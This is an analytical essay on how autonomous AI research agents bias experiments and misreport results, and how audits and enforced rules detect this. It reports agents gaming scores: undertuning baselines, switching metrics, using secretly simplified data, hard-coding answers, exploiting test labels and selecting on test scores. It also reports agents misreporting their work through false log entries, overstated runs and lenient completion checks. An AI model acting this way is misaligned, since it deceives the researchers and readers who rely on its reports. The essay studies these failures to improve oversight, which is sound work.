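The three audits found that the paper disagreed with the code or files in 67%, 38% and 72% of cases, but they counted different things. The 38% includes invented results, and the 72% covers only code that departs from the claimed method. Lee and colleagues also mention a rate of roughly 80% from an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, a rate that combines fabricated and invalidated results.

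The figures also can't show whether agents are improving. Codex with GPT-5.4 had such disagreements between paper and code in two of 39 papers in ResearchArena, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had them in five of 15 in *Into the Unknown*. But the newer model's projects came with far more requirements, and each gave the paper and the code another point on which to disagree, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is less honest.

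None of the three audits applied the same check to the code and logs of human researchers. Zhang and colleagues compared their agents' papers with 200 human-written ones, but only through an automated reviewer that was given just the manuscripts. The rates therefore do not show that agents bias comparisons more often than people do.

Undertuning is the largest gap in the audit evidence. To measure it, an auditor would have to count the settings the agent tried for each method, check that the ranges were reasonable, and ideally rerun the baseline with an equal budget. Checking the paper against the code is not enough, because the two will match if the agent correctly reports an undertuned baseline.

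More than half the submissions in *Into the Unknown* fell short of the requirements for reproducing the baseline, which suggests that baselines often received too little work. The total does not show how often baseline scores were lowered, because an agent could miss the requirements either by training the baseline badly, which would lower the score, or by failing to keep the required records, which would not.

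A count of unequal tuning can easily miss cases, as one run in AutoResearchEval shows. Gemini 3.5 Flash was designing a controller with six adjustable settings. It tried 15 combinations and kept the best one, but did not tune the baseline equally. If the two controllers had been equally good and all settings had been chosen at random, the best of 15 attempts would have beaten a single baseline attempt about 94% of the time. Fei and colleagues use this run to illustrate "search space local optimization", which they define as adjusting minor settings instead of exploring a wider range of solutions.

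## Do agents do this to look good, or by mistake?

Gemini 3.5 Flash tried 15 settings for its own controller and did not tune the baseline equally. The log shows what it did but not why. It may have been trying to report the largest gain it could, or it may simply have neglected the baseline. We can ask whether the agent would have taken the same shortcut if doing so had lowered its score, without deciding whether a language model has intentions. If it would have, the shortcut was a mistake or a convenience; otherwise, the agent took it because it raised the score.

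### Four explanations

One explanation is that agents are rewarded for high scores. Many control programs keep whatever scores best, and Miyai and colleagues' agent keeps revising its method until it beats the baseline. Making a better method is hard, while leaving the baseline untuned or testing on easier data takes almost no effort. An agent that tries many things under such a rule will sooner or later win in one of these easier ways, and the control program will keep the result, even if the language model isn't being dishonest.

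Agents also change an experiment when it times out, runs out of memory or crashes. They switch to something that runs, as in the implementation drift that turned a tree search into a simpler planner. This can favour the paper even when the score played no part in the decision. An agent usually spends most of its effort on its own method, so when it has to cut something, it may well cut back the baseline.

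The agent may also lose track of its plan. It writes the plan early, runs dozens of experiments, and drafts the paper from summaries and recent files. If it then checks the paper leniently, it misses errors of every kind.

Finally, the agent may be copying faults from published papers. Language models learn how to do research partly from these papers, many of which compare a carefully tuned method with a poorly tuned baseline.

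These explanations can all be true of one agent, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Direction of the errors | Errors should become more common when |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Nearly always favourable to the claim | the pressure to beat a score grows |
| Obstacles | Mixed, depending on which part was hard to run | experiments are slow, costly or prone to crash |
| Lost plan | Mixed | the work gets longer and the records messier |
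| Habit | Mostly favourable, as in human papers | papers in the same field are lax |

### Do the errors favour the agent's method?

The most useful test is whether the errors tend to favour the agent's proposed method. Honest errors should hurt the method about as often as they help it. If an audit found 20 errors in comparisons, 15 or more would favour the method by chance only about 2% of the time.

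A brief search found no study that counted how often any of the three moves helped the agent's proposed method and how often it hurt it. *Beyond fabrication* came close. Its annotators traced 47 wrong numbers in agents' papers to their actual sources, but they did not record whether each error helped or hurt the proposed method. If all 47 had clearly done one or the other, 31 in the same direction would have been enough to reject an even split at the usual 5% level.

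Several of its examples look like mistakes. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, which matched the time in seconds recorded in a log for one step. An agent trying to make its results look good would have no obvious reason to use that number. Another paper gave a configuration setting, 0.1000, as an experimental result. A third reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the proposed method's, which may have made the method look better or worse, depending on its real score.

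Other errors in the same set of papers tend to make the work look more thorough than it was. The benchmark's judge found a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. This too could happen by mistake. If an agent copies planned numbers, such as ten seeds, into the paper without checking them, the paper will overstate the work whenever the agent falls short of its plan. Agents probably fall short of their plans much more often than they exceed them, so careless copying would produce mostly favourable errors.

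The experiments by Luo and colleagues provide two small counts. In the metric test, the runs that reported only one assigned metric split almost evenly between the flattering and the unflattering one. In the runs with partial or synthetic data, six of the seven scores were above the ceiling for the assigned data. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below the ceiling, at least six of seven would fall above it about 6% of the time. However, the researchers describe inspecting the code of at least one run whose score had exceeded the ceiling. If high scores prompted the inspections, the inspections would have been more likely to find favourable departures.

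The closest thing to a larger count comes from *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results. Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. When agents concluded that a change had brought no improvement, they were wrong 1% of the time on a task of speeding up model training and 20% of the time in chip design.

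This looks like strong optimism, but an agent that misjudges good and bad changes at the same rate could produce a similar pattern if real improvements are rare. Suppose it tries 1,000 changes, of which 100 really help, and misjudges a quarter of each kind. It will recognise 75 of the good changes and wrongly approve 225 of the others, so only 25% of its claimed improvements will be real. It will dismiss 700 changes and be wrong about 25 of them, or 3.6%. In chip design, by contrast, the changes agents dismissed turned out to be improvements about as often as the ones they approved, so their verdicts carried very little information.

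Shi and colleagues also looked for manipulation in 70 runs on another task, improving language models after their initial training. The manipulations they counted include training on test items, choosing a seed by its score, and reporting a score on part of the test set as the score on all of it. A run with k instances scores 1/(1 + k), so a clean run scores 1 and a run with one instance scores 0.5. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 over 12 runs and GLM-5.2, which did worst, averaged 0.77, so at most one of GPT-5.5's runs and five of GLM-5.2's can have contained an instance. By this measure most runs were clean, although a language model judged the runs and undertuned baselines weren't counted.

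#### How selection gives honest errors a direction

The direction test can suggest a motive where there was only selection. Suppose an agent produces five equally good versions of its method, and each contains an honest error that is equally likely to raise or lower the score. If the agent keeps the highest-scoring version, its error will be favourable unless all five errors were unfavourable, which has a 1 in 32 chance. About 97% of the errors in finished papers would then favour the proposed method, although the agent had made them at random. To separate motive from selection, an auditor would have to count errors in all the runs, including the discarded ones.

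### What the control program selects

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for this kind of selection. In both systems, the language model that chooses which of several attempts to develop further or report has access to the test scores, which are meant only for the final evaluation.

The researchers collected 20 projects from the systems' runs. They took five candidate experiments from each project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance, and asked the system to pick the best one. Then they inverted the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and asked again. They repeated each choice ten times, for 200 trials in each condition. A selector that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way in both conditions.

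| Rank on training and validation | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores inverted | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

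With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate, but it did so in 49% of trials when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. The 200 trials were ten repeats of each of 20 projects, so they are weaker evidence than 200 independent observations would be. But even if all ten repeats of each project had given the same answer, The AI Scientist v2 would have gone from choosing the worst candidate in none of the 20 projects to choosing it in about ten, which is very unlikely to be chance. Agent Laboratory's rise would be about two projects out of 20, which could be chance.

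A program that does badly on its training data but well on the test data should raise suspicion, even though researchers ultimately care about performance on new data. One common reason for that pattern is that the test was too easy. A selector that picks such a candidate half the time may also pick a run that has replaced the test set with easier data without disclosing it. Luo and colleagues blame the partial and synthetic datasets they found on internal feedback of this kind, which they say favours expedient solutions. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. A direct test would plant a secretly simplified experiment among the candidates and measure how often the system chose it.

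Choosing the highest-scoring runs can greatly magnify a rare fault. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents, each tested with two language models, improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of the six pairings 52 times and scored the results on a million flights that the agents never saw. Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, either by training on a labelled file meant for evaluation or by computing features from the batch of flights they were scoring. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. The best of them reached an AUROC of 0.829, against 0.770 for the best run that kept the rules.

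If a user picked 20 of these runs at random and kept the one with the highest score, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that it was one of those seven, although they make up only 2% of the runs. The violations are closer to leakage than to the three moves. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka make no claim about intent, but intent doesn't affect which run a user would keep by choosing the top score.

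They also summarise an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) that bears more directly on reward. A user who could see only a public score kept pressing the agent to raise it. Agents exploited the public labels earlier when pressed harder, and explicitly telling them not to use those labels mostly stopped them. Forgetfulness would not explain the effect of pressure.

### One loop, two agents

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* that different agents behaved differently under the same reward rule, which suggests that the rule alone is not enough to produce shortcuts. The agents worked in the same kind of loop that the Amazon team used, which keeps only the edits that improve a score. They edited a program that had to read automatic transcripts of recordings, identify which Quran verses were recited, divide the transcript by verse, and reject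 recordings that were not recitation. The score added up the errors on these three tasks, so lower was better, and a program that rejected everything scored 2.0.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each made three attempts with the same instructions and a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. In the first study, the agents worked on the same recordings used to score them, and each failure report included the correct verses.

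Claude Code averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007, where lower is better, but Codex got its score partly by memorising. Its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and one program mapped a single garbled transcript straight to its answer. Claude Code hard-coded no verse numbers, declined to write special rules for individual recordings, and stopped after 12 or 13 experiments. At that point Codex's lead was much smaller, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude Code's 0.062 to 0.088.

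The loop rewarded both agents for memorising, but only one did it. The reward may therefore be part of the cause, but it can't be all of it. The instructions also did not forbid what Codex did.

In the second study, the researchers kept 107 of the 258 recordings out of the agents' reach and told both agents so. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated each run from the others. Codex then typed in no verse numbers. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that the paragraph telling the agents about the withheld recordings ended the memorising, but their evidence doesn't establish that. They acknowledge that they made four changes at once, and that two of them made memorising useless whether or not the agents were told.

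On the held-out recordings, Codex's programs made fewer errors than Claude Code's in detecting and dividing verses (0.085 against 0.121), although the researchers had expected Codex's programs not to transfer. Codex had memorised answers in the first study, but it built the more accurate core method in the second. One of its three programs accepted a recording that was not recitation, which made its overall average worse. With three runs per agent on one task, the difference may not hold elsewhere, and the researchers do not present it as a lasting trait of either product.

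### Shortcuts that hurt the agent's own result

Reward does not easily explain a shortcut that lowers the agent's own score. An early example comes from *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 20 tasks in language-model research. One agent had about 21 hours left and had started a training run that would take about ten. It decided that training was too slow, wrote that its time was limited, and stopped the run to look for a simpler approach that might train faster. The result was worse than it could have been, and Wu and colleagues call this behavior impatience.

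The agent had enough time to finish, so the obstacle was partly imaginary. If it had done the same to a baseline, the paper would have reported a false gain, and an auditor might have thought the agent did it deliberately. Another agent had to generate worked reasoning as training data. After failing to produce it with a language model, the agent wrote a few fixed templates and pasted each question and answer into them. Wu and colleagues say that this kind of substitution often followed such a tool failure, as the obstacle explanation predicts. These cases involved 2025 systems and show that such behaviour occurs, but they do not show how common it is now.

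Losing track of the plan can also leave work undone without improving the score. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the script's list instead of from the plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never been scheduled. Lee and colleagues found lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected, so mistakes of this kind could often go unnoticed.

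However, studies have not found more faults in an agent's longer runs than in its shorter ones, as we would expect if agents lost track of their plans over time. *Beyond fabrication* found that longer runs in the same benchmark had lower integrity scores, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for the agent and the task. Slower agents were less reliable. Lee and colleagues likewise found no meaningful relationship among runs by the same agent. An agent can still lose track of its plan early, as Claude Fable 5 did when it wrote the launch script.

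Habit is the explanation with the least evidence. Wu and colleagues noticed an agent using an older, slower software library and suggest that the better one may have been too new to appear much in its training data, but this example concerns software rather than baselines. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study tended to compare themselves with older methods. Habit could explain that, but older methods are also often easier to run. A proper test would give the same agent similar problems from fields with strict and lax standards for baselines, but the search found none.

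Some evidence also suggests that agents knew what they were doing. *Beyond fabrication* describes InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they were aware of the selection. When Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. This case involves run selection rather than a weakened baseline or switched metric, and awareness does not prove that the agents meant to mislead, but forgetfulness cannot explain what they did.

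Many of the misreported numbers look like mistakes. But the selection experiment and the effect of pressure show how mistakes and shortcuts can lead to favourable results when work is judged by a score. It is unknown how much of the bias in agents' papers comes from mistakes and how much comes from scoring.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

A reader who wants to know whether a method works can mostly ignore why an agent reported a false gain, since the gain is misleading whatever its cause. The cause matters somewhat more when the reader has found one error and must decide how far to trust the rest of the paper. If the agent took a number from the wrong log, its other errors may make its results look better or worse than they are. If it kept whatever raised its score, the other favourable results deserve more suspicion than the unfavourable ones.

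The right fix depends on the cause. An independent check against the original plan would catch a missing seed or an unscheduled experiment. It would do little about a selector that prefers high test scores, because each candidate might match its own paper. Developers would have to hide the test scores from the selector instead. More computing time could help an agent whose experiments really time out, but it would not have helped the agent that stopped training with 21 hours left.

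A wrong diagnosis can also make matters worse. If an agent makes honest mistakes, asking it to revise its paper until it passes an automatic check may remove many of them. If the agent instead does whatever raises its score, it may learn to pass the check without fixing the experiment. Training a model not to exploit scores would not have prevented Claude Fable 5's four missing experiments, which were absent from the list its checker used.

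## Why is the paper alone not enough to tell?

Readers often cannot tell from the finished paper that an agent biased a comparison, because a fair experiment and an unfair one can produce the same text and the same table.

### Two experiments, one results table

Suppose two agents each test a new method for spotting fake reviews. Both report that the new method scored 82.8% and the baseline 80.0%, and both list the final settings of each program.

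The first agent tried twenty settings for each method, which raises each score by about 2.8 points, as in the earlier calculation. Its new method is better, with a random setting scoring 80.0% on average, compared with 77.2% for the baseline. The second agent tried twenty settings for its new method but only one for a baseline that is just as good, so the whole gain comes from the extra tuning.

Neither paper says how many settings each agent tried. That number is in the agent's logs, and perhaps in its code. Switched metrics and undisclosed simplifications can be just as hard to detect from the text. If a paper reports only accuracy, the researcher may have assigned that metric, or the agent may have also computed F1 and left it out. The sentence "the dataset contains 7,000 training reviews" is true even if the agent's code loaded only 500 of them.

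### Signs a reader can look for

Some papers do contain clues, although each has an innocent explanation too.

| Sign in the paper | What the agent may have done | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline scores far below its published result | Built or trained it badly | The data split or the inputs differ |
| The test set has an unexpected size | Used a subset or generated new data | Routine cleaning removed some items |
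| The metric is not the one the task named | Switched after seeing the scores | The named metric does not suit the data |
| There is no account of how the baseline was tuned | Left it at its default settings | Kept the description short |

Readers can spot the first three signs only if they know something the paper may not include, such as the baseline's usual score or the wording of the assignment. This information does not always exist, since the symbol task that Luo and colleagues invented had no published baselines, and agents that choose their own topics have no assigned metric.

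A reader can sometimes guess the size of the test set from the scores. With 100 items, every accuracy is a whole percentage, while with 10,000 items only about one score in 100 will end in .00. The test set in the label-noise experiment had 10,000 items, but Agent Laboratory reported 71.00% in the run that used a subset and 66.00% in the run that used synthetic data. A reader could have questioned both scores. But three runs that the researchers did not flag also had scores ending in .00, perhaps because the agent had rounded them.

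### A test with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the paper. For each of four faults, they built a set of 200 projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half of which had the fault. The faults were a poor choice of benchmarks, leakage of test data, misuse of metrics, and post-hoc selection, which here means reporting whichever experiment did best on the test set.

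A language model, a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each project contained the fault, answering yes or no. In one setting it received the task description, the paper and a set of rules for detecting that fault. In the other it also received the logs and the code. In the table, hits are the faulty projects it flagged, and false alarms are the clean projects it flagged.

| Fault | Paper alone: accuracy | Hits | False alarms | With logs and code: accuracy | Hits | False alarms |
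|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the papers, the model was right in 51.4% of 800 judgements. Guessing would give 50%, and chance alone moves the result by about 1.8 points, so the model did no better than guessing. On leakage, it flagged clean papers more often than faulty ones. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose for every fault.

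Some of this contrast comes from how the researchers made the faulty examples. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers planted these faults by hand. For leakage, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data, and edited the logs to match. They do not mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, the model could only guess from them whether there was leakage, and its failure illustrates why the paper alone is not enough but does not test that claim.

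Planted faults may also be easier to spot in the logs than natural ones. Adding logs and code raised detection accuracy by 34.5 points for leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse, but by only 15 and 16.5 points for the other two faults, which the systems had apparently produced themselves. The smaller gains probably better reflect how much logs and code help in practice.

Luo and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, but this does not match their table. For benchmark choice, a rise from 115 to 145 correct answers out of 200 gives a p-value of about 0.002. The rise is still unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for four tests.

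The experiment also did not include an undertuned baseline among its four faults, though that is the hardest case for a reader. An auditor with complete logs could count the settings the agent tried for each method. That looks easier than judging whether a benchmark is appropriate, but the experiment did not test it. A newer model would probably make better use of the logs and code, but given only the paper, it still could not detect a fault if the paper left out the fact that would reveal it.

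### What a flag is worth

Half the projects in the experiment were faulty. If faults are less common among real papers, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. With h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of papers with the fault,

share of flagged papers that are faulty = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose an auditor with the logs and code checks 1,000 papers, of which one in five is faulty. With a hit rate of 78.3% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, it flags 157 of the 200 faulty papers and 240 of the 800 clean ones. Only 157 of the 397 flagged papers, or about 40%, are faulty. That share would be 12% if one paper in 20 were faulty, and 72% if half were.

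A flag from such an auditor is therefore only a reason to look more closely. A pass is more informative, since only 43 of the 603 papers it passes, or 7%, are faulty. With the paper alone, the same auditor is almost useless, because about 21% of the papers it flagged would be faulty, and so would 19% of those it passed.

These figures come from audits in which the researchers told the model which single fault to look for. An auditor checking for all four would raise more false alarms. If false alarms for the four faults occurred independently, at the rates found with logs and code, about 77% of papers with none of these faults would be flagged at least once.

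### Reviewers who read and reviewers who run the code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a much larger study by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, found a similar weakness in reviewers that see only the text. Maier (2026) describes the November 2026 preprint in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, posted them with their code and data, and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory founded a journal with agents as referees and editors too.

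The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts (69%), but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%), in which the agents had disclosed the limitation. The agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Unlike the missing tuning count, the disclosure was in the text for them to read. This failure matters a great deal for simplified experiments, because whether the paper misleads depends on whether it discloses the simplification.

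A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' objections into scripts and ran these on the deposited data. Major objections overturned a paper's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. The referees had raised many real problems, but only running the scripts showed which objections overturned a conclusion.

Reading the code also exposed faults quickly. When the referees stopped during an outage, the agent editor inspected the code of three waiting submissions and found within 15 minutes that none of it matched what the papers claimed. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark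 answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

These cases are closer to leakage and fabrication than to a weakened baseline, but they show how little readers can learn about an experiment from a polished text. Two text-only Gemini judges rated 202 of the agents' papers about two points higher for experimental rigour, on a ten-point scale, than matched preprints by people. But all 21 text-only judge configurations the study tested failed a basic check that used text with scrambled words, so high marks from such judges are weak evidence that an experiment was rigorous.

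Agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested, but this check would also miss an undertuned baseline. The agents were much worse at interpreting results than at checking numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Many agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers.

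### Comparing the paper with its code

Comparing a paper with its code finds different faults from reading the paper for signs of misconduct. *Beyond fabrication* broke down the judgements from *Into the Unknown* by type of check. Checks on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, checks on whether the agent had disclosed what it held fixed failed 32%, and checks for hard-coded results failed only 1%.

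One example of what such an audit reads comes from Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first conference at which AI agents were both the primary authors and reviewers. It received 315 submissions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. AI reviewers narrowed these to 80, and human reviewers helped choose the final 48.

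In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), Claude Code audited submission 284, which presented BadScientist. This system writes fake research papers to test whether language-model reviewers will accept them. One of its tricks is to leave the strongest competitors out of its baselines.

Claude Code checked the program files, settings, results folder and list of required software. It confirmed that the code contained the 25 starting ideas and six sets of tricks described in the paper, and that the code would write four papers for each combination. But the results folder held only a link to an outside website, and the submission included no script for calculating acceptance rates. The submission reported acceptance rates of 67% and 82% for fake papers with exaggerated gains. Claude Code could not verify either figure and rated the submission high risk.

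Claude Code also wrongly marked the model names GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 as a critical problem, saying that no such models existed as of January 2025. The audit dates from October 2025, and OpenAI had released all four by August. Claude Code had apparently relied on outdated knowledge, and a reader who trusted its summary might have suspected that the experiments never took place. The submission probably won one of the conference's three prizes, since one of the winning papers examined whether an AI agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers.

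An auditor that checks each claim in the paper against the code may also miss what the paper leaves out. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of discrepancy. In a conflict, the paper and the code disagree. In a code omission, the paper describes something the code lacks. In a paper omission, the code does something important that the paper never mentions. If an agent's code keeps only 500 training reviews and the paper gives no number, that is a paper omission.

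Liu and colleagues therefore have some agents work from the paper to the code and others from the code to the paper. In a preliminary test on discrepancies from real research papers, they compared a single GPT-5.4 agent with a simple team that worked in both directions. The single agent found 58.7% of the known discrepancies, and 91.5% of its reports were correct. The team found 75.0%, but only 74.2% of its reports were correct. For every 100 real discrepancies, the team would find about 16 more than the single agent and raise about 21 more false alarms.

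The false alarms arise because code contains many details that no paper needs to mention. Whether a detail matters also depends on the paper. Storing numbers at lower precision is central to a paper about making models smaller, but usually incidental in one about a new network design. The full Dude system filters out such details and has its agents recheck claims they may have read too much into. Liu and colleagues report that this raised the share of discrepancies found by up to 22.8% and the share of reported discrepancies that were correct by up to 9.0%. Their scoring leaves out valid discrepancies that are missing from the dataset's list, so the results measure how well the system finds known problems, not how many it would find in a new paper.

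### Searching the full record

Code shows what an agent's final program does, but often not what the agent tried and discarded. An auditor needs the project's history to see that, and the history can run to millions of lines of logs and code. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that makes this history searchable. The system saves every request to an agent, the resulting report and a copy of any code involved. Separate audit agents can trace a claim to the analysis behind it, repeat the analysis, or return to an earlier point in the project.

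When the researchers inserted errors into the system's claims, an audit agent identified them with an F1 score of 96.5%, which means its precision and recall were both at least 93%. Luo and colleagues' judge scored only 0.75 with logs and code, but the models, faults and records all differed, so the gap doesn't show how much an auditor gains from better records. The test was also favourable because the record contradicts a corrupted claim, but it may not contradict a result that depends on an undertuned baseline.

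Queen and colleagues also ran a study with human reviewers. The share of findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high among reviewers with an audit agent as among those with only the paper and code. This suggests that the paper and code are not enough for human reviewers either. But the reviewers with the agent had both a fuller record and an AI assistant to search it, and the study cannot separate their effects. The ratio also doesn't show how high either share was, since it would be nine for 90% against 10% or for 18% against 2%.

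The audit agents found at least one error that nobody had planted. An agent had gained access to the test set while developing a model. The researchers found the round where this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions on the agent's environment and repeated the affected work. With only the finished paper, they could have rejected the result but not easily repaired it.

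Even a full record helps only if it is accurate. Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may not catch misuse that leaves no trace in the logs. Claude Opus 4.8's false log entry about random seeds, described earlier, would have misled an auditor who trusted the agent's notes. The record therefore also has to include the commands the agent ran and their outputs.

### The developers' reply

Nihar Shah, one of the three researchers who tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, said that the faults had taken "a lot of sleuthing" to find, and that researchers who use such systems might unknowingly publish work that contains such faults. He presented the findings at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver. *Science* reported on them in 2026, with replies from the systems' developers, and NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* relays that report.

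Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory and later co-led the study of 936 agents, said the core findings deserved to be taken seriously and that current systems already come with disclaimers that people must oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, a co-developer of The AI Scientist v2, said the developers do not advocate using the systems to produce science and then publishing "the outputs as is".

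NDTV makes the misconduct sound worse than the preprint does. It describes agents fabricating results when experiments went badly, whereas Luo and colleagues report undisclosed changes to the data.

The developers' reply fairly answers anyone who treats these systems as finished products. But it does not help a journal editor or a reader who receives only the paper and can't tell whether anyone oversaw the work. A disclaimer also does not make oversight effective. A researcher who carefully reads the agent's draft, but not its logs or code, has the same evidence as the judge who sees only the paper.

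## Which experimental rules prevent these moves, and do they work?

An editor who receives only the paper cannot repair a biased comparison, but the researcher running the agent can set rules that make one harder to produce. The researcher can put a rule in the agent's instructions or build it into the control program, which then stops any run that breaks the rule.

### A rule for each move

Three rules help prevent weakened baselines. The simplest is an equal tuning budget, where the control program counts the settings tried for each method and allows both the same number. Rodrigues and colleagues showed that equal counts are not enough, so the two methods also need comparable starting points and search ranges.

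The second rule requires the baseline to come close to its published score, on the same data, before the agent may test its own idea. This would have stopped the project in which the rewritten Dreamer performed 95% below established benchmarks. Because training involves chance, the rule has to allow a small shortfall, which can still make the agent's idea look like an improvement when it isn't. The rule also fails if nobody has published a score, or if the published score came from an undertuned program.

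Under the third rule, a person or a separate model with no stake in the proposed method builds the baseline.

To prevent metric switching, the researcher records the chosen metric in a dated file before the runs. The agent submits its predictions, and a program it cannot edit computes the score and enters it in the results table. The program fills in the table because an agent could otherwise report a different metric in the paper, even without changing the scoring code.

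To detect undisclosed simplifications, the control program records how many rows enter training and how many training steps the agent runs, and compares both with the plan. It can also compute a *hash* of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the agent replaced 7,000 real reviews with 7,000 invented ones, the row count would still match, but the hash would not. These checks don't detect whether the agent has replaced a tree search with a simpler planner, so the agent must also list its departures from the plan in the paper.

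### The rules applied to one experiment

Suppose a researcher gives an agent the fake-review task, with 7,000 training reviews and F1 as the assigned metric. An earlier paper reports an F1 of 0.80 for the baseline, which uses only the words. The agent's program also uses the hour of posting, which doesn't help, so a fair comparison would show no gain. Without enforced rules, the agent trains on 500 reviews, tries twenty settings for its own program and one for the baseline, and reports accuracy instead of F1 because its program's lead is larger on accuracy.

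| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty settings for each program | The baseline's single trial | Twenty baseline settings from a poor range |
| Baseline must reach an F1 of 0.79 | A baseline that training on 500 reviews has crippled | A shortfall of 0.01, or a published score that was too low |
| Another model builds a words-only program | A better classifier that the agent never tried | A weak baseline, if the other model does no better |
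| A locked program computes F1 and fills in the table | Accuracy in place of F1 | An abstract that stresses accuracy anyway |
| Checks on the hash, rows and training steps | 500 reviews, or 7,000 invented ones | Code that keeps only the first ten words of each review |
| A list of departures from the plan | Any change the agent admits | Any change it forgets or hides |

Even with all six rules in force, a small false gain could go undetected. The agent might search a poor range of learning rates for the baseline, and the baseline could still reach 0.79 and pass. If the new program then reaches 0.80 with a better range, the paper will report a gain of 0.01 that comes from the learning rates rather than the hour of posting. Only the outside baseline could expose this, and only if the other model built a better classifier.

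### Is it enough to state the rules?

Writing these rules into the instructions would take much less work than enforcing them, but agents may not follow them. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents received every condition that the judge later checked, and most of their papers still failed on integrity. Lee and colleagues also found that 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the required files or records. The requirements included a dated plan written before the evaluation runs, which an auditor needs to tell whether the metric was chosen before the results were known.

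No group of agents worked without the rules, so this does not show that stating them has no effect. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, followed most of them, satisfying 97.8% of the integrity questions. A single clear prohibition may work better than a long specification, since an instruction not to use the public labels mostly worked in the experiment on user pressure.

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, compared instructions against built-in checks more directly. Chen gave agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small tasks, such as training a model or exporting a chart. One version relied on prompts that told the agent to reflect on and criticise its work. This version claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could not verify any of these successes.

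The full system, EviBound, has two checks. Before any code runs, the agent must submit a contract that names the metrics, the output files and an identifier for the run, and three reviewing agents must approve it. After the run, a program queries MLflow, a tool that records experiments, to confirm that the run exists, finished and produced the files. The program also checks any metric values the contract requires. With both checks, Chen verified seven tasks, and the first check blocked the eighth. The total time rose from 24 to 26 minutes, or about 8%.

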